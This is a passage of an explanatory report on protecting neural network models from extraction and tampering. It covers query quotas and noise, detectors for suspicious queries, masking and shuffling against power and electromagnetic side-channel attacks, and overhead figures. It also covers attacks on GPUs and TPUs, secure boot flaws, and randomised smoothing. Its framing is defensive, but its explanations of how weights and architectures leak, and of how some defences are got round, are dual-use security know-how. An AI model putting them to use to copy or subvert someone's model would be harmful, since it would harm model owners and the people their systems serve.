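But many real customers need more than 1,000 queries. A bank that reads a million cheques a day needs a quota at least that large, and an attacker with the same quota could send 3 million queries in three days. The provider would then have to rely on other obstacles. For example, the attack by Carlini and colleagues needs raw outputs calculated with 64-bit precision, which a bank has no use for. Quotas usually apply to accounts, so someone with several accounts gets several quotas. Quotas also don't affect an attacker who owns the device and can run the model offline, unless the device itself counts queries.

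Adding random noise to the answers makes each query less informative. If the noise is different every time, an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. After $n$ repeats, noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ leaves an error of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so reducing the noise tenfold takes 100 times as many queries. Noise and quotas therefore work better together than separately. The provider could also give the same noisy answer whenever it receives the same input, which would make simple repetition useless.

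*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) tests more selective noise on systems that predict the costs of several options and choose the best one. The defence sometimes changes the choice when the system is close to switching to another option. An attacker learns most from these cases, while users lose little because the options are almost equally good. In the experiments, which included recommending short videos, the defence increased the attackers' prediction errors at the numbers of queries tested. The theoretical guarantee covers attackers who treat the altered answers as genuine, and the paper leaves attackers who allow for the defence to future work.

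Protecting a model by returning its second choice would probably harm a classifier more than a recommender. A viewer may not mind a video service's second choice, but a digit classifier that answers "1" for a smudged 7 has made a mistake.

### Looking for suspicious queries

Some providers may prefer to watch for attacks rather than make every customer's answers worse. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) describes three detectors, PRADA, SEAT and MMD, that check queries for signs of extraction before the model answers.

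Some published attacks are much easier to detect than others. Liu and colleagues sent images with pixel values between −1,000 and 1,000, which a service could simply reject. A detector might also flag kennen-i's crafted images. But kennen-o sends 100 ordinary pictures of digits, none of which is suspicious on its own. A detector strict enough to flag such a small set would presumably also block some paying customers.

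*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* also covers defences that act later. Some alter a language model's responses to make them less useful for training a copy. Others put a hidden signal in the responses and look for it in a suspect model, which may help an owner prove theft but doesn't prevent it. The paper argues that these defences need different measurements, because a good score for detecting queries doesn't show whether a copy trained on the responses would work.

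NIST's 2025 guidance lists query limits, detection of suspicious queries and designs that resist side channels as defences against model extraction. It advises caution with all of them because a determined attacker with enough resources can get around them.

### Masking the values

An attacker with a probe doesn't need informative outputs from the model. Correlation analysis works because the attacker can use a guess at a weight to predict a number inside the chip, and the signal the probe measures depends on that number. Masking breaks this link by splitting the secret into random parts, called shares, and having the chip process each share separately.

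Suppose the weight is 3 and the chip works with whole numbers from 0 to 255, wrapping around to 0 after 255. In one run, the chip might split the weight into two shares, 201 and 58, which add up to 259 and wrap around to 3. If the input is 5, the chip multiplies each share by 5 and gets 237 and 34. These add up to 271, which wraps around to 15, the correct product. In the next run, it might split the same weight into 100 and 159. The results are then 244 and 27, which also add up to 271 and wrap around to 15.

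An attacker who correctly guesses the weight predicts a signal for 15, which has four ones in binary. The chip instead handled two numbers in each run, with six and two ones in the first run and five and four in the second. Since it picks a new split each time, neither result alone has a fixed relation to the weight, and collecting more traces of just one doesn't help.

The two shares together still contain the secret, so an attacker who combines their signals can learn something about it. *BLACKJACK* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) explains that splitting a value into $d$ shares protects against an attacker who analyses fewer than $d$ of them at once. More shares make the attack harder but add overhead. According to *Double Strike* (2026), this overhead grows quadratically, so going from two shares to four would roughly quadruple it.

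A chip can multiply each share of a number separately, but it can't apply ReLU that way, because whether the number is negative depends on all its shares, so designers need special circuits for this step. The shares also have to add up exactly, which is easy with integers but not with floating-point numbers, where each addition may round the result. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) notes that researchers have demonstrated masking for networks with integer weights. Many large models use 16-bit floating point, so their owners could not adopt the same method without changes.

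### Shuffling the order

Shuffling changes the order in which the chip processes the weights, so a neuron's 64 weights, for example, are multiplied in a new random order for each image. The sum stays the same, except for possible floating-point rounding differences, but an attacker who looks at the same moment in every trace usually sees a different weight each time.

Ganesan and colleagues tested shuffling as a defense on a small ARM microcontroller. Without it, 100 traces were enough to recover every weight of a small network. With it, a copy built from the weights they recovered from an MNIST classifier was 11.7% accurate, compared with 92.9% for the original and about 10% for guessing among ten digits.

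Earlier researchers had shuffled operations in software, but Ganesan and colleagues found that the program's random choices affected the chip's power use. An attacker could use this to learn the order of operations and undo the protection. They therefore designed BlackJack, a small circuit inside the processor that chooses the next operation. A formal verification tool found no side-channel leaks in the design. They had not built the chip, so their experiments used an ordinary chip with random orders loaded beforehand.

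They estimate that an attacker would need a number of traces proportional to the number of possible orders. For 64 weights this is

$$64! \approx 10^{89}$$

which would take about $4 \times 10^{78}$ years at 1,000 traces a second. This is probably far too optimistic. Correlation analysis doesn't need the whole order, because a weight that is equally likely to appear at any of 64 moments still appears at a given moment in one run out of 64. The usual estimate is that the correlation falls to about 1/64 of its original value, so the attacker needs about $64^2$, or 4,096, times as many traces.

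The experiments used too few traces to show which estimate is right. In a test with 16 weights, the unprotected attack needed 30 traces, so the usual estimate for the shuffled version would be $30 \times 16^2$, or 7,680, but Ganesan and colleagues used no more than 1,000.

Shuffling can still give strong protection if it covers enough operations. The first layer of the paper's MNIST classifier has 128 neurons with 768 weights each, which makes 98,304 multiplications. If each were equally likely to happen at any point, the same estimate would raise the number of traces needed from 100 to about a trillion, which would take 30 years to record at 1,000 a second. This is still far below the figures in the paper.

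### What these defences cost

The next table gives the reported overheads for protected neural networks. The figures for BlackJack, software shuffling and two of the masked designs come from their own papers. *PermuteV* (2025) gives the figures for the masked FPGA engine, which protects both weights and architecture.

| Defence | Running time | Chip area |
|---|---|---|
| Masked engine on an FPGA | 3.5% | 5.9× |
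| Masked accelerator, fully connected layers only | 1.4× | 1.64× |
| Processor modified for masking | 2× | Not given |
| Shuffling in software | 40% to 271% | None |
| Shuffling with BlackJack | 0.56% on average | 2.46% |

A masked design can be almost as fast as an unprotected one if the manufacturer accepts a much larger chip. Software shuffling needs no new chip, but on average it doubled the running time. An earlier paper reported an overhead of only 18%, which Ganesan and colleagues attribute to the very small network it used. BlackJack adds far less overhead and increases power use by just 3.28%, but a manufacturer has to build it into the processor.

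Different papers can report quite different overheads for the same defence. *ShuffleV* (2025) describes a processor that shuffles a program's instructions and inserts dummy ones, without changes to the software. In its recommended configuration, neural networks took 3.88% to 25.83% longer to run. *PermuteV*, which proposes a rival design, puts ShuffleV's overhead at 13.7% to 41.8% and its extra chip area at 22.7%. The two papers may have used different programs or settings, so a buyer would need to measure the overhead on the intended network.

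Lower-overhead defences have a mixed record. Some randomly skip less important parts of the calculation, which reduces computation and makes the signal less predictable, but *Double Strike* reports breaking the first defence of this type. Masking's advantage is that its designers can prove what it protects against, and Brosch and colleagues suggest that critical sectors may need this despite the overhead.

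### Hiding time and weakening the signal

Masking and shuffling are mainly meant to protect the weights. They don't necessarily hide the architecture, because a shuffled layer still does the same number of multiplications. Shuffling also doesn't change how long the activation function takes to run, which may identify the function.

Constant-time code prevents timing leaks by making an operation take equally long for every input. To hide which activation function a network uses, a designer would also have to make the faster functions as slow as the slowest. Other signals can still leak information when the timing is equal. The constant-time ReLU that Coqueret and colleagues attacked still showed clearly whether a neuron was on or off.

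Hardware designers can reduce such differences with balanced circuits, which switch the same number of bits whatever the data. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* lists extra chip area and delay as drawbacks. It also covers noise-generating circuits, which use more power. In the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, modest noise multiplied the number of traces needed for a working copy by 40, so noise can delay an attack considerably without making it impossible.

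Random delays have a similar weakness. The graphics processors that Horvath and colleagues attacked already had an unsteady clock, so the researchers spent a day or two aligning the traces. A designer who adds delays should expect attackers to align the traces too.

Shielding reduces the emissions that leave a device and hardly slows the device down, but it raises the price. It suits a device that an attacker can approach but not open. A device that an attacker could buy also needs tamper resistance, such as a case that erases the model when opened. The power cable may still carry a signal. Maia and colleagues recovered architectures with a sensor beside the cable, so the power supply needs filtering too.

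### Chips that do many calculations at once

Shuffling works best when a chip does its calculations one after another, because there is no order to change if all the neurons in a layer run at the same time. Brosch and colleagues recommend masking and shuffling for small accelerators that do fewer than 15 calculations at once. They found that parallelism gives larger accelerators some protection, although BarraCUDA shows that it doesn't make a graphics processor safe.

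BarraCUDA suggests a defence that needs no masking or shuffling. A convolution normally starts its running total at zero and adds the bias at the end. If it starts with the bias instead, an attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together. With 16-bit numbers, this raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to about 4.3 billion. An attacker who found the right pair could presumably continue one weight at a time, so the extra guessing would be needed once per kernel. The defence doesn't work for the 8-bit networks the paper studied, which store the bias in a different format.

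Kurian and colleagues propose several ways to protect the architecture from TPUXtract. The chip could do dummy operations before the first layer and between layers, or run unrelated work at the same time, so the attacker's reference signals no longer match. A developer could also combine layers in the model file, though this requires modifying the software libraries, or use an ensemble to make the signal harder to interpret.

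Another proposal is to change the order of the layers from run to run, which could only work for layers that don't depend on each other. In MobileNet V1, each layer uses the previous one's output, so its layers can't be reordered. Kurian and colleagues did not test any of these ideas or estimate their overhead.

Three of the same researchers later tested a defence for the weights in *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025). Existing methods need changes to the hardware or compiler, which the owner of an Edge TPU can't make, so the developer instead trains several versions of every layer, with weights that are as different as possible but do the same job. The device picks one version of each layer at random for each image. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible networks.

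To train a network with several versions of each layer, the developer picks one version of each layer at random for every batch of images and adjusts only those versions. Each version of a layer therefore learns to work with any version of the next. A term in the training objective also encourages the versions to differ.

The Edge TPU can't follow an instruction such as "if the number is 2, use version 2", so the network multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the results. For convolutional layers, the chip has to run all the versions and multiply the unwanted outputs by 0. The model's size and running time therefore grow in proportion to the number of versions.

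Kurian and colleagues measured leakage with the same t-test as the BarraCUDA researchers, comparing traces for a fixed input with traces for random ones. In the most diverse configuration, the score fell below the threshold of 4.5 in most of the network, but the remaining layers still leaked. Accuracy changed by less than 1%. The score also depends on the number of traces. If a small difference in the average signal remains, four times as many traces double the score, so a layer that scored 4 would score 8 and exceed the threshold.

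This defence also doesn't address TPUXtract. It is designed to protect the weights, which TPUXtract never recovered, from an attacker who already knows the architecture. An owner who wants to protect both the weights and the architecture would need to combine this defence with another.

### The manufacturer's advice

Horvath and colleagues told Nvidia about BarraCUDA in September 2023. Two months later, Nvidia rated the problem low severity and advised users to follow its guidelines for preventing physical access to secure systems.

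Advice to restrict physical access is reasonable for a server in a locked room. It is much less useful to a company that sells robots or cameras with Nvidia chips inside, because every customer has physical access. The attack's low severity rating is easier to defend if it reflects the work involved, since the early layers of one network took up to 20 million traces, but the rating doesn't give the company a way to protect its product.

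### Protecting the machine around the model

Cloud customers face a different problem because their models run on someone else's computer. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps its data encrypted in memory and blocks other software, including the operating system, from reading it. Confidential computing applies the same idea to cloud services. Some recent data-centre graphics processors support it, and data stays encrypted as it moves between them and the main processor.

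These systems are meant to stop a cloud administrator or another tenant from copying the weights directly. They don't protect against a customer who sends queries, because the protected model still has to return outputs. They also typically don't protect against someone who measures power or electromagnetic emissions, since the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them.

Encryption also doesn't hide when the chip uses its memory. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* describes a 2018 attack on an accelerator whose data in memory was fully encrypted. The attackers used the order and size of its memory accesses to narrow the possible architectures for AlexNet to 24. They could also work out the ratios between weights and biases because the accelerator didn't store zero outputs. *No TPU Left Behind* mentions a later attack that recovered models from an encrypted commercial accelerator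 design for FPGAs.

Techniques such as oblivious RAM can also hide the pattern of memory accesses, but Ganesan and colleagues put the overhead of oblivious RAM at 100 times, and it wouldn't hide the power signal.

Other defences protect against hostile programs that share the processor's cache. The operator can give each customer a separate part of the cache, which wastes some of it, or keep changing where the data goes, which slows the programs down. The operator can also monitor the processor for unusual cache activity. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* notes that researchers have mostly tested such monitoring on attacks against encryption, so it isn't clear how many attacks on neural networks it would catch.

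### Keeping the model unaltered

These defences are all meant to keep the model confidential. If the owner mainly fears that someone will replace or alter the model, the weights don't have to be secret. The developer can publish them with a digital signature, a code that only the developer can create but anyone can check. The device loads the weights only if they match the signature. Attestation extends this to remote machines. The machine sends signed evidence of the software it is running, which a customer can check before sending data.

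A signature check only helps if the program doing the checking is genuine. Devices therefore use secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the next as the device starts. ONEKEY's *Security Advisory* describes how someone with physical access can bypass secure boot on Nvidia's Jetson Xavier, Orin and Thor devices. ONEKEY rates the flaw as high severity (7.0 out of 10) because an attacker could run their own code, change data and read confidential information. The advisory lists software updates that fix the flaw.

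An attacker who can run code on a Jetson Orin device, such as the Orin Nano that Horvath and colleagues attacked, might not need a probe. Fixing ordinary security flaws may therefore protect a model better than reducing electromagnetic emissions.

A signature also doesn't protect against attacks made after the weights have loaded. For example, an attacker can use a laser to cause errors while the chip is calculating. Ganesan and colleagues cite research in which four such errors were enough for a misclassification. They argue that shuffling makes such attacks harder because the attacker no longer knows when the chip will use a particular weight.

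### Robustness when the attacker knows the model

Adversarial examples don't alter the model, so signed weights and attestation don't protect against them. The model itself has to classify slightly changed inputs correctly. NIST lists three main approaches, including adversarial training and formal verification. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires more computation. Formal verification aims to prove that no small change to an input can alter the classification, but it is hard to apply to large networks.

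Randomised smoothing, the third approach, gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on secrecy. The service makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier chooses most often. If it chooses that label with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is more than a half, no change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of the ideal smoothed classifier. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and $R$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. The guarantee holds even for an attacker who has every weight.

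The guarantee is fairly small. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the limit is about 0.32. For a digit image of 784 pixels, this allows every pixel to change by only about 0.011, on a scale where black to white is 1. Papernot and colleagues changed pixels by 0.3 when they attacked MetaMind. The service also has to classify many noisy copies of each input to estimate $p$, which multiplies the computation needed for each answer.

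NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly tested defences against adversarial examples on weak attackers and published them, and that stronger attacks have then broken them. It recommends testing against attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it. If a classifier passes such a test when the attacker has its weights, it should be at least as hard to fool when the weights are secret. A classifier that resists an attacker with a poor surrogate may still be fooled by one with a better surrogate.

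### How much to rely on secrecy

Keeping a model's design secret makes some attacks harder. Hu and colleagues could force a chosen wrong answer much more easily when they knew the target's design almost exactly, although predicting the target's family helped Oh and colleagues only a little when any wrong answer would do. Secrecy may therefore be worthwhile as an extra obstacle, particularly if it has no drawbacks.

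Owners also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to adversarial examples. They may have spent a great deal on training, or a model trained on medical records may reveal something about the patients. In these cases the leak itself is harmful, so protection with high overhead, such as masking, can make sense even if it doesn't make the classifier more robust.

The case against relying on secrecy comes from cryptography, where designers have tried since the nineteenth century to make ciphers that stay secure when an enemy knows everything except the key. A network's weights are a poor substitute for a key, because an attacker can make effective adversarial examples with a copy that has some of them wrong, as Qaiss and colleagues found.

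Such a copy lets the attacker test attacks in private. Ganesan and colleagues give the example of a neural network that detects fraudulent card payments. A thief with a copy could test hypothetical payments on it to find ones it accepts, and the bank would see no failed attempts.

Replacing a leaked model is also harder than replacing a leaked key. A bank can issue a new key quickly, but new weights require more training, and a network retrained on the same data may be vulnerable to many of the same adversarial examples. A stolen copy soon goes out of date if the original keeps changing, as Proofpoint's newer engine did. A camera maker, however, would have to train a new model and install it on every camera already sold.
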